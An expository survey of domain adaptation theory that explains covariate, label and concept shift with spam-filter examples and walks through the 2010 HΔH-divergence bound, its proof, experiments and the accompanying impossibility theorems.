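# Domain Adaptation Theory in Surveys, Textbooks and University Lectures

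## What domain adaptation theory studies

Domain adaptation theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program that learns from examples will do on new ones. It deals with models that learn from one kind of data and are then used on another. Researchers look for conditions under which such a model stays accurate, and try to prove that under other conditions no learning method is guaranteed to succeed.

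*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates domain adaptation with a user who trains a spam filter on an office mailbox and then imports its settings at home. Office mail is almost all professional, so the filter was trained on very few personal messages and may discard them as spam. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use a similar example, in which a company wants to adapt a filter trained on its current users' mail for a new user. They expect the old mail to help, provided that users mostly agree on what counts as spam.

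The office mailbox is the source domain, the distribution that supplies the labelled training data. The private mailbox is the target domain, the distribution on which the trained model will be used. A domain covers both the inputs and their labels. The wider field of transfer learning also includes cases where the inputs or labels are of different types, such as transferring knowledge from images to text. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines domain adaptation as the case where the possible inputs and labels stay the same and only their probabilities change.

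### Error, and the guarantee for a single domain

A prediction rule takes an input, here a message, and returns a label, here "spam" or "legitimate". The learner (the training algorithm) chooses its rule from a hypothesis class, H, which the designer fixes in advance. A very simple class would contain every rule that flags a message when its number of promotional words reaches some cutoff.

The error, or true error, of a rule on a domain is the probability that it mislabels a random input from that domain. Every rule therefore has a source error and a target error, and the user at home cares only about the target error. Nobody can observe either of them directly, but the learner can compute the empirical error, which is the share of its training messages that the rule gets wrong.

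Empirical and true error can be far apart. A rule that memorises the training messages and passes everything else as legitimate has an empirical error of zero, but it misses every new piece of spam. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this gap. It holds with high probability over the random draw of the training sample. It also usually holds for all the rules in H at once, which matters because the learner picks its rule after seeing the sample.

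How small the gap must be depends on how flexible H is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025), course notes from the University of British Columbia, starts with threshold rules on a line, and the cutoff rules are of this kind. If a message has five promotional words, a cutoff of four flags it and a cutoff of six lets it through, so both labels are possible. But if two messages have three and seven promotional words, no cutoff flags the first and passes the second. Every other pair also has a labeling that no cutoff can produce, so the VC dimension of the class is 1. Straight-line boundaries in a plane are more flexible. They can label some sets of three points in every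 possible way, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

For a class of VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $m$ independent examples, the version in Redko and colleagues reads

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{empirical error} + \sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(d\,\ln\frac{2em}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that an unlucky sample breaks the guarantee. With cutoff rules, 10,000 training messages and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root comes to about 0.08. A filter that makes 2 percent mistakes in training then has a true error of at most about 10 percent, barring a one-in-twenty accident. The guarantee gets expensive quickly as the class grows. A filter that adds up weighted counts of 1,000 different words and applies a cutoff has a VC dimension of 1,001, and with the same 10,000 messages the square root is larger than 1. Since no error can exceed 1, the bound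 is then empty. A million messages bring it down to about 0.19.

All of this assumes that the training messages and the future messages come from the same distribution. When they do not, the proof fails at the step that uses Hoeffding's inequality, as Kouw and Loog point out. The inequality limits how far the average over a sample can be from the average over the distribution that produced it, but not from the average over any other distribution. More office mail therefore gives a better estimate of the source error but does not limit the target error.

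### Three ways in which domains differ

To get any further, one has to assume something about how the domains are related. The probability of meeting input $x$ with label $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The standard kinds of shift come from letting one factor change while its partner stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between the two domains, but each input has the same label probabilities in both. The private mailbox has more party invitations and fewer meeting requests, but any given message is equally likely to be spam in either mailbox. Kouw and Loog illustrate this with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer in the main square meets mostly people from the centre, who tend to say yes, and too few from the outskirts, who tend to say no. The interviewer can correct for this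 by weighting each answer according to how over- or under-represented that sort of person is. In the same way, a learner can estimate target error from source data by multiplying each mistake by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the probability of the input in the target divided by its probability in the source. The label probabilities are equal in both domains, so they cancel out of the ratio and the learner needs no target labels.

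Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the messages within each label look the same as before. The name is unfortunate, since no individual message changes its label. It is also called prior shift, prior probability shift or target shift. Suppose that a certain word appears in 10 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate messages, in both office and private mail. If 20 percent of office mail is spam, a message with this word has a one-in-three chance of being spam, and a filter that uses only this word should let it through. If 60 percent of private mail is spam, the chance rises to three in four, and the filter should block the message.

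Adapting to label shift is also possible without target labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains the method for any number of categories. Suppose the filter flags 90 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate messages in held-out office mail, and 58 percent of all messages at home. If $q$ is the share of spam at home, then $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.58$, so $q = 0.6$. The calculation would give the same answer if the label shift assumption were false, but the answer could then be wrong.

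In concept shift, the labels of the same inputs change. For example, a concert announcement may be junk mail at work but not at home. D2L gives the example of American soft drinks, whose names vary by region, and Kouw and Loog mention a medical prognosis task in which the definition of a "complication" changes between training and use. Weighting does not help here. Learning the new relation between inputs and labels requires examples of both together, so Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation is impossible without labelled target data.

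The older literature uses these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions in use and found that most authors take covariate shift to leave $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, but one paper defines it as a change in $p(y \mid x)$, and another gives two conflicting definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also relate the choice of shift to whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines the label, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, which suggests label shift.

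Real moves between domains usually involve more than one kind of change. The new mailbox probably has different messages, more spam and an owner with different tastes. Ben-David and colleagues let both the inputs and their labels change and still prove something useful, provided that some single rule in H does well in both domains. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called such problems "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve", which is too strong as a general claim. Kouw and Loog say more carefully that learning in the general case is often impossible unless the domains are related in some other way that a method can exploit.

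### Learning without target labels

Most of the theory concerns unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data only. The private messages have arrived, in other words, and nobody has marked any of them. (Ben-David and colleagues also treat the easier case in which the new user has begun to mark a few by hand, and work out how much weight those few should get against the large source sample.)

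Without some assumption about the shift, no amount of unlabelled target data can show whether a learner will do well on the target domain. In D2L's example, the target domain has the same pictures of cats and dogs as the source, in the same proportions, but the two labels are swapped. A learner that does well with the original labels fails completely with the swapped ones, and it cannot detect the swap because the unlabelled pictures look the same in both cases.

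Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, likewise starts from the premise that target labels cannot be predicted meaningfully without assumptions about the shift. Tasche notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks, and studies a combination of the two. Under this broader assumption, several different shifts can fit the data when the only information about the target is the distribution of its inputs, so further constraints are needed to choose among them.

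Covariate shift rules out the flipped labels, since it holds the label of each picture fixed. Some difficulty remains, because the target may contain inputs that never occur in the source. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it more exactly as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability.

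The cutoff rules show how a learner can fail outside the source support. Suppose that legitimate office messages contain at most two promotional words and that office spam always contains six or more. Cutoffs of three, four, five and six then all have a source error of zero. Now suppose that 30 percent of private mail consists of newsletters with three to five promotional words. For a user who wants them, a cutoff of six is right, and a cutoff of three gives a target error of 0.3. For a user who regards them as spam, the reverse holds. Both users have the same office mail and the same unlabelled private mail, so the learner receives the same data and classifies each newsletter correctly for one user and wrongly for the other. The two target errors therefore add up to at least 0.3, and one of them is at least 0.15. This happens even though covariate shift holds in both cases and each user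 has a rule in H that makes no mistakes in either mailbox.

Chen and Xia make the general point that the source distribution does not determine label probabilities for target inputs outside its support, so no source sample could reveal them. Asking whether the labels of these inputs have changed therefore means comparing them with something undefined, and source data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption of covariate shift for them.

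Weighting fails there as well. D2L points out that an input with positive probability in the target and none in the source would need an infinite weight. Tasche rules out such cases by assuming that whatever has zero probability in the source also has zero probability in the target, and calls this a rather strong assumption. Even full overlap may not be enough in practice. In an example from Kouw and Loog, source and target are both bell curves centred on zero, so they overlap everywhere. The source has variance 1, and once the target variance exceeds 2, the weights have infinite variance. A single training example is then likely to get nearly all the weight, so the learner effectively ignores the rest.

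D2L describes a case in which this sort of gap cost a startup a substantial amount of money. The startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or many other factors unrelated to the disease. D2L calls this extreme covariate shift and says that conventional methods were unlikely to correct it. The training data included few or no healthy older men, whom the test would have to identify as healthy.

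### Two questions about the theory and its teaching

The following sections cover two questions. The first is when the theory shows that success cannot be guaranteed. In 2010 researchers published an upper bound on target error and a set of impossibility theorems, and most later work builds on these. The second is whether the people who teach this material connect it to a practical problem in AI safety. Developers test a model on some inputs, but after release it receives others. It may be impossible to verify the model's behaviour on untested inputs, meaning those where nobody has checked whether it behaves correctly.

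The teaching works are Sinno Jialin Pan and Qiang Yang's survey of transfer learning and some of its successors, the book and survey by Redko and colleagues, and university lectures in statistics, learning theory and deep learning. They are only a selection, so a theorem missing from all of them may still be taught elsewhere.

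## The 2010 bound on target error, step by step

In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published an upper bound on target error. A learner can compute most of the bound from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The work grew out of two shorter papers, from 2006 and 2007. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the bound as the "cleanest mathematical entry point" to the subject.

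The proof compares rules with each other as well as with the correct labels. Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the source error and target error of a rule $h$. Let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ be the probability that two rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a random source input, and let $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the same probability for a random target input.

### A first bound, from total variation distance

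One way to compare two distributions is to look for the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them. Twice that difference is the total variation distance:

$$d_1 = 2\,\sup_{B}\,\bigl|P_S(B) - P_T(B)\bigr|$$

Here $B$ can be practically any set of inputs, and "sup" stands for the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no inputs in common. For every rule $h$, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

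$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + d_1 + \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\bigr\}$$

where $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ are the probabilities that input $x$ has label 1 in each domain. The last term is the average difference between them, and it is zero under covariate shift. The proof goes from source to target in two moves. Replacing the source labels by target labels, with the inputs unchanged, adds at most the average difference in labels. Replacing the source inputs by target inputs then makes some mistakes more frequent, but the total increase cannot exceed $d_1$.

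Nobody can estimate $d_1$ from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) studies the easier case in which an input can take only $n$ different values. Its test of whether two distributions are close needs a number of examples that grows slightly faster than $n^{2/3}$, and the paper cites a proof by Valiant that every such test needs at least on the order of $n^{2/3}$. For a spam filter, $n$ is the number of possible messages, and for continuous inputs it is infinite.

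The distance also does not depend on H. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) mentions two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5 and yet have a total variation distance of 0.2. Suppose that the source is uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the target is the same except that such numbers never occur. The change hardly affects a rule that compares its input with a threshold, because every interval has the same probability in both domains to within about one in a billion. The bound still adds 0.2 to the source error.

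### Counting only disagreements between rules

Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect when a stream of measurements, such as the strengths of metal beams from a factory, changes its distribution. They compared probabilities only on a chosen family of sets, the ones the user cares about. If the family consists of all intervals from minus infinity up to some point, this gives, up to the factor of 2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the gap between two distributions on a line.

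In domain adaptation the sets that matter are those on which two rules in H disagree. If one of the rules is correct, the disagreements are the other rule's mistakes. The HΔH-divergence is therefore

$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2\,\sup_{h,h' \in H}\,\bigl|\epsilon_S(h,h') - \epsilon_T(h,h')\bigr|$$

The divergence is never larger than the total variation distance and can be far smaller. Two threshold rules disagree on the interval between their thresholds, so for this class half the divergence is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. In the ninth-decimal example, this difference is about one in a billion.

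The divergence involves inputs only. The labels come in through the joint error,

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,\bigl[\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h)\bigr]$$

and $h^*$ denotes the rule that achieves this minimum. If λ is small, some single rule in H does well in both domains. The learner need not know which one.

### The bound and its proof

For every rule $h$ in H,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

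The proof uses a triangle inequality for errors. If $h$ mislabels an input, then either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ there or $h^*$ mislabels it too, so $\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h,h^*)$. And wherever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so $\epsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_T(h) &\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h,h^*) \\
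&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} \\
&= \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line of the proof moves from target to source using the disagreement between two rules, which can be counted without labels. The proof does not assume covariate shift.

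The first version of the theorem, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), assumed that both domains share one labelling function. It mistakenly used $d_H$, which compares how often a single rule outputs 1 in the two domains, instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues corrected this in a footnote in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2007).

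A class of two spam filters shows why the correction matters. Suppose each filter flags half of the mail in both mailboxes, so $d_H$ is zero. They flag the same half at work but opposite halves at home. If one filter is always right, the other makes no mistakes at work but is wrong about every message at home. The second filter's source error is zero, as are $d_H$ and λ, yet its target error is 1.

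### A worked example

Let each rule label an input 1 if it lies below a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Source inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$, target inputs are uniform on $[0.2, 1.2]$, and the true threshold is 0.5 in both domains.

A learner that chooses $t = 0.55$ mislabels the inputs from 0.5 to 0.55. These inputs have probability 0.05 in each domain, so the source error and target error are both 0.05. The interval from 0 to 0.2 has probability 0.2 in the source and 0 in the target, and no interval has a larger difference, so half the divergence is 0.2. Since $t = 0.5$ makes no mistakes in either domain, λ is 0. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.25, five times the actual target error.

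If the inputs above 1.0 are relabelled as 1, the labelled sample stays the same, because the source has no such inputs. The unlabelled target inputs don't change either. Covariate shift still holds, because each input has the same label in both domains. But the rule now also mislabels everything from 1.0 to 1.2, which raises its target error to 0.25. No threshold rule can fit the new labels. The lowest combined error still comes from $t = 0.5$, which makes no errors on the source but mislabels a fifth of the target, so λ is 0.2.

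| | Inputs above 1.0 have label 0 | Inputs above 1.0 have label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of $t = 0.55$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| λ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Bound on target error | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Actual target error | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Without target labels, a learner can estimate only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. Their sum, 0.25, happens to be at least as large as the target error in both cases, because half the total variation distance is also 0.2 here, and under covariate shift the target error cannot exceed the source error by more than that. Impossibility theorems from the same year show that a small source error and a small divergence do not guarantee a small target error in general.

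### Estimating the terms

To estimate the divergence, take $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, mark each one with the domain it came from, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the best classifier in the class gets a share $err$ of them wrong, the empirical divergence is

$$\hat{d} = 2\,(1 - 2\,err)$$

A classifier that can only guess has an error of one half, which gives a divergence of 0, while a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2. A classifier that labels inputs in a set $A$ "source" and all others "target" is wrong on source inputs outside $A$ and target inputs inside it, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - [P_S(A) - P_T(A)]\bigr)$. The formula works because the classifier with the lowest error is the one whose set $A$ makes $P_S(A) - P_T(A)$ largest.

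For the HΔH-divergence, $A$ has to be a set on which two rules in H disagree, which in the worked example is an interval. The best choice is to answer "source" from 0 to 0.2 and "target" everywhere else, with an error of 0.4. The formula then gives a divergence of 0.4, half of which is the 0.2 in the table.

The result depends on H. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with source and target points that a straight line cannot separate but a curved boundary separates fairly well, so the divergence is much larger for the class with curved boundaries. Enlarging H can lower λ and never raises it, but it can also raise the divergence and never lowers it, so a larger class cannot improve both terms.

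With an allowance for sampling error, the theorem reads

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d}_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of H and $\delta$ is again the probability of an unlucky sample. (The factor 4 could be 2, since the lemma behind it bounds the whole divergence and the theorem needs only half.) For cutoff rules, 10,000 unlabelled messages from each mailbox and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is about 0.19. For the filter with 1,000 word counts it is 5.6, which is useless, and a million messages from each mailbox bring it down only to 0.68. The source error in this formula is the true one. To use the empirical error instead, one has to add the sampling term of the single-domain bound as well.

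For linear classifiers, even getting close to the smallest possible error when separating the two domains is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. In practice, people train a classifier on a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes. If this classifier misses the best way to separate the domains, the estimated divergence is too small. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower limit on the empirical divergence, but a valid bound needs an upper limit.

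λ cannot be estimated from such data, however much there is. In ordinary learning, a class with no good rule is easy to detect because every rule in it makes many mistakes on a large training sample. The 2006 paper explains that this check can fail in adaptation because the labels can agree with some rule in H throughout the source but be far from every rule in H in the target. It also expresses the belief that this does not happen in realistic problems if H is rich enough. The 2010 paper adds that estimating λ requires target labels, and that anyone with enough of them for an accurate estimate would not need to adapt a source classifier.

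Source data can still be useful when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues point out that if every label is reversed in the target, the source still determines the target labels completely. In the example with the swapped cat and dog labels, the pictures have the same distribution in both domains, so the two errors of any rule add up to 1 and λ is 1. Someone who knew about the reversal could invert a good source classifier to label the target pictures.

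### Mixing source and target labels

The new user may also have marked a few messages by hand. Ben-David and colleagues consider $m$ labelled examples, a share $\beta$ of them from the target, and a learner that minimises a weighted sum of its mistakes:

$$\alpha \times \text{empirical target error} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{empirical source error}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the learner ignores the target labels, and with $\alpha = 1$ it ignores the source. Let $\hat{h}$ be the rule that the learner ends up with and $h_T^*$ the rule in H with the lowest target error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

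$$\epsilon_T(\hat{h}) \le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2(m+1)) + 2\log(8/\delta)}{m}} + 2(1-\alpha)A$$

Here $A$ is the sum of half the empirical divergence, its sampling term (with a slightly different constant) and λ. The product of square roots measures sampling noise. It is smallest at $\alpha = \beta$, when every example has equal weight, and it grows if a few target examples get most of the weight. The term with $A$ accounts for the error from learning on the source domain, and it disappears at $\alpha = 1$.

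Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best $\alpha$ is 1 once the number of target examples reaches $d/A^2$. A learner that uses only $m_T$ target examples has a sampling error of roughly $\sqrt{d/m_T}$, and once this falls to $A$, the source data can only make the bound worse. For $d = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Beyond it, the bound is lowest without the source data, even if the supply is infinite.

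Below the threshold, the best weight lies somewhere in between. With 1,000 target and 2,500 source examples and the same $d$ and $A$, the best weight is $\alpha = 0.53$, although target examples make up only 29 percent of the data. Ben-David and colleagues also describe a case in which there are too few source examples to be worth using, even though target examples are scarce. Their formula does not quite support this, because below the threshold the best $\alpha$ is always less than 1, so even a tiny source sample gets some weight.

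These results concern the $\alpha$ that minimises an upper bound on target error, so source data could still help a learner past the threshold, although the theorem does not show that it would. The calculation also requires a value for $A$, which contains λ.

The theory extends to several sources, each with its own weight. Blitzer and colleagues give the example of predicting a person's sex from height when the training data include more women than men. Weighting the men more heavily makes the mixture match the target population, so the learner finds the best cutoff. This can work even if neither group alone resembles the target.

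### Experiments with taggers and product reviews

The 2006 paper tested the idea on part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. The source was the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 tagged sentences, and the target was a collection of biomedical abstracts. The researchers used a million words of untagged text to estimate the divergence. They compared the original 3 million yes-or-no features with two ways of compressing them into 200 numbers. One was a random projection, and the other was structural correspondence learning, a method for finding features that play similar roles in both kinds of text.

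| Features | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The random projection makes the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it also destroys information that the tagger needs. Structural correspondence learning makes the texts hard to tell apart while keeping that information, and it has the lowest target error. With the original features, the divergence is close to its maximum of 2, which makes the bound uninformative, yet the tagger still tags three words in four correctly and is not far behind the best.

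The main experiment in the 2007 and 2010 papers was on sentiment classification: predicting from the text of an Amazon review whether the customer had given the product one or two stars (negative) or four or five (positive). The researchers discarded three-star reviews. The target was clothing reviews, and the possible sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The researchers represented each review by how often the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs appeared in it, and trained linear classifiers with different values of $\alpha$.

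A classifier that tried to tell each source from clothing provided the distances. On a scale from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for perfectly separable, Blitzer and colleagues report 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen goods. They first compared these four sources, using 2,500 source reviews and 1,000 target reviews. Next they kept DVDs as the source and varied the number of target reviews from 250 to 2,000. Finally they fixed the target sample at 2,500 and varied the number of DVD reviews from 250 to 2,500. (The 2010 paper puts the labelled reviews at 1,600 per product type, which is hard to square with these sample sizes.)

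More distant sources led to higher target error, as the theory predicts. More target reviews lowered the error and moved the best $\alpha$ towards 1. The curves of measured error against $\alpha$ had roughly the same shape as the theoretical ones, and the $\alpha$ that minimised the theoretical curve also gave a low measured error.

That is encouraging, but the theoretical curves were not the theorem. The researchers plotted

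$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}\right)} + (1-\alpha)\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is the measured distance and $C$ is about 1,600. They left out λ on the grounds that one sentiment classifier probably works for all products, since words of praise are much the same everywhere. They also dropped the sampling term of the divergence because the unlabelled sample was "large". It had between 5,000 and 6,000 reviews per product type, and for 5,500 reviews the term in the theorem comes to about 9.

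Even the simplified formula gives a bound of 1.58 for books at $\alpha = 0$, although the error it bounds cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues say that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers and wanted to compare the shapes of the curves. They did not tune the curves individually. Blitzer and colleagues note that a separate $C$ for each curve would have given them complete control over where the minimum fell, so they used one value throughout.

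The evidence for dropping source data is weaker than the papers suggest. For DVDs, the theory predicts that source data should be dropped once there are 3,130 target reviews, but the 2007 plots stop at 2,500. With 2,500 reviews from each domain, the formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.91, so the experiment shows only that the source data lose most of their value.

### What does not follow from the bound

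The bound limits the average error, so a filter with a target error of 1 percent can still get every message of a certain kind wrong, provided that this kind makes up no more than 1 percent of the mail. In the worked example, the rule with a target error of 0.05 mislabels every input between 0.5 and 0.55. The average is also taken over one particular target distribution, so if the user's mail changes again, someone has to redo the calculation with new samples.

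A large value does not prove that adaptation will fail, either. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example with threshold rules in which source inputs are uniform on $[0, 2]$, target inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the true threshold is 0.5. About half of the source inputs fall in the target range, and the target error of any rule is at most twice its source error. A learner can therefore reduce its target error to zero with source data alone, about as fast as with target data. But the interval from 0 to 1 has probability 0.5 in the source and 1 in the target, so half the divergence is 0.5 and the bound never falls below that. Hanneke and Kpotufe use a narrower divergence, which compares each rule only with the correct one, and get 0.25. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) also found a range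 of situations in which fast learning from source data is possible while such divergences remain large.

This is partly because the divergence is calculated from the worst pair of rules in H, including rules that no sensible learner would choose after seeing the source labels. It also has the same value in both directions, although adaptation can be much harder in one direction than in the other. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) construct a case with inputs on four arcs of a circle, where every rule is a line through the centre and all the lines cut the same two arcs. Adapting from the cut arcs to the uncut ones is easy, because labels on the cut arcs determine where the line runs and therefore the labels on the other two. The reverse is hard, because all the rules agree on the uncut arcs, so labels there give no information about the line.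 The best possible learner has an average error of 0 in the easy direction and 0.25 in the hard one.

In another example from Dong and colleagues, half the divergence takes its maximum value of 1, yet the best learner makes no mistakes. Source inputs lie on a vertical segment centred on the origin, and target inputs lie on a parallel segment to the right, at an unknown height. The true boundary is the line from the origin through the middle of the target segment. They point out that the learner can tell which side of the line has label 1 from one labelled source input, and can locate the middle of the target segment from the unlabelled target inputs. This works only if the learner knows beforehand that the boundary passes through the middle of the target inputs, and the bound cannot take that knowledge into account.

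## The 2010 theorems on when adaptation cannot be guaranteed

The 2010 bound adds half the HΔH-divergence and λ to the source error. The need for both terms could have reflected a limitation of simple learners. The earlier guarantees mostly concerned learners that choose a rule from the source sample alone and use unlabelled target data only to estimate how badly that rule might do. A learner could also use the target data to choose the rule. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even such a learner cannot guarantee low target error when only one of the two terms is small, even if covariate shift also holds.

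### What counts as a guarantee

In these theorems, a learner is any procedure that takes a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and returns a rule. The rule need not belong to H. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the target error of its rule exceeds the lowest target error in H by at most $\varepsilon$. A set of conditions suffices for adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains that meets them, with sample sizes that depend only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

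A small divergence and a small λ are together enough if H has a finite VC dimension. Some rule in H has a source error of at most λ, so a learner that minimises its mistakes on a large source sample has a source error not much above λ. By the bound, its target error is at most about $2\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$. This learner uses no target data. In his slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) comments that such results can be read as answering "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

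### The two theorems

The first theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice. The second shows that covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice either. Both have the same form. For every $\tau > 0$, however small, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes $m$ and $n$, there is a way of labelling the target inputs for which

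- λ (in the first theorem) or the divergence (in the second) is at most $\tau$,
- covariate shift holds, and
- the learner's rule has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

The order of these clauses matters. The distributions come first, so the designer of a spam filter may know exactly which messages arrive in each mailbox and how often, and may collect as many as they like. This does not help, because the labels of the private messages come last and can depend on the learner.

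The proof needs only two candidate labellings for each pair of distributions. One would not be enough, because some learner will always happen to guess it. As a learner's samples grow, at least one of the two labellings will make it fail again and again, so more data cannot make it reliable under both.

### Two users with the same mail

An extreme version of the newsletter example proves the first theorem for cutoff rules. Suppose the private mailbox receives only the newsletters, which never arrive at work. As before, one user wants all of them and another considers them all spam, covariate shift holds for both, and each user has a cutoff that makes no mistakes in either mailbox, so λ is 0.

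When newsletters made up 30 percent of private mail, the learner's two target errors added up to at least 0.3. Now they add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Any given pair of samples is also equally likely for either user.

Each possible pair of samples leads the learner to a rule with an error of either at least 1/2 for the first user or more than 1/2 for the second. This divides the pairs into two groups whose probabilities add up to 1, so one group has a probability of at least 1/2, and choosing the corresponding user gives the theorem. This argument is for a learner that does not use random numbers, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the idea also works for one that does. A learner that ignored the data and tossed a coin for each newsletter would have an average error of 1/2 for both users, and no learner can guarantee a lower average error for both.

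The first theorem requires that, on some region of inputs, the sets that the rules in H label 1 are nested, and that there are at least three of them. Cutoff rules meet this condition, since lowering the cutoff only adds to the flagged messages. With three nested sets, two of the rules must agree on some inputs and disagree on others, so one can put the source where they agree and the target where they disagree. The proof in the paper uses the same two-labellings argument with a more complicated construction.

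### The interleaved points

The second theorem requires two domains that the rules in H can barely distinguish. Ben-David and colleagues achieve this by interleaving the inputs. With a small step $\xi = 2/23$, the twelve inputs are $0, \xi, 2\xi, \dots, 11\xi$. The six even multiples are the target inputs, all with label 1, and the six odd multiples are the source inputs, all with label 0. Within each domain every point is equally likely. H contains the threshold rules, which label an input 1 if it lies below $t$.

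Source and target points alternate, so an interval can contain at most one more point from one domain than from the other. Half the divergence is therefore 1/6. The rule that labels everything 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. Moving the threshold just past the first target point corrects one target error without mislabeling any source point, which lowers the sum of the two errors to 5/6. To correct the next target point, the threshold has to pass a source point and mislabel it, so the smallest possible sum, λ, is 5/6.

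For the all-0 rule, the source error is 0, half the divergence is 1/6 and λ is 5/6, so the bound is 1, which equals the rule's target error. (The paper lists $\xi$ for the distance and $1-\xi$ for λ, or about 0.09 and 0.91, which does not match a direct count.) With 1,000 points in each domain, half the divergence is 0.001 and λ is 0.999. The domains are then almost indistinguishable by any threshold rule, yet the all-0 rule still gets every source point right and every target point wrong.

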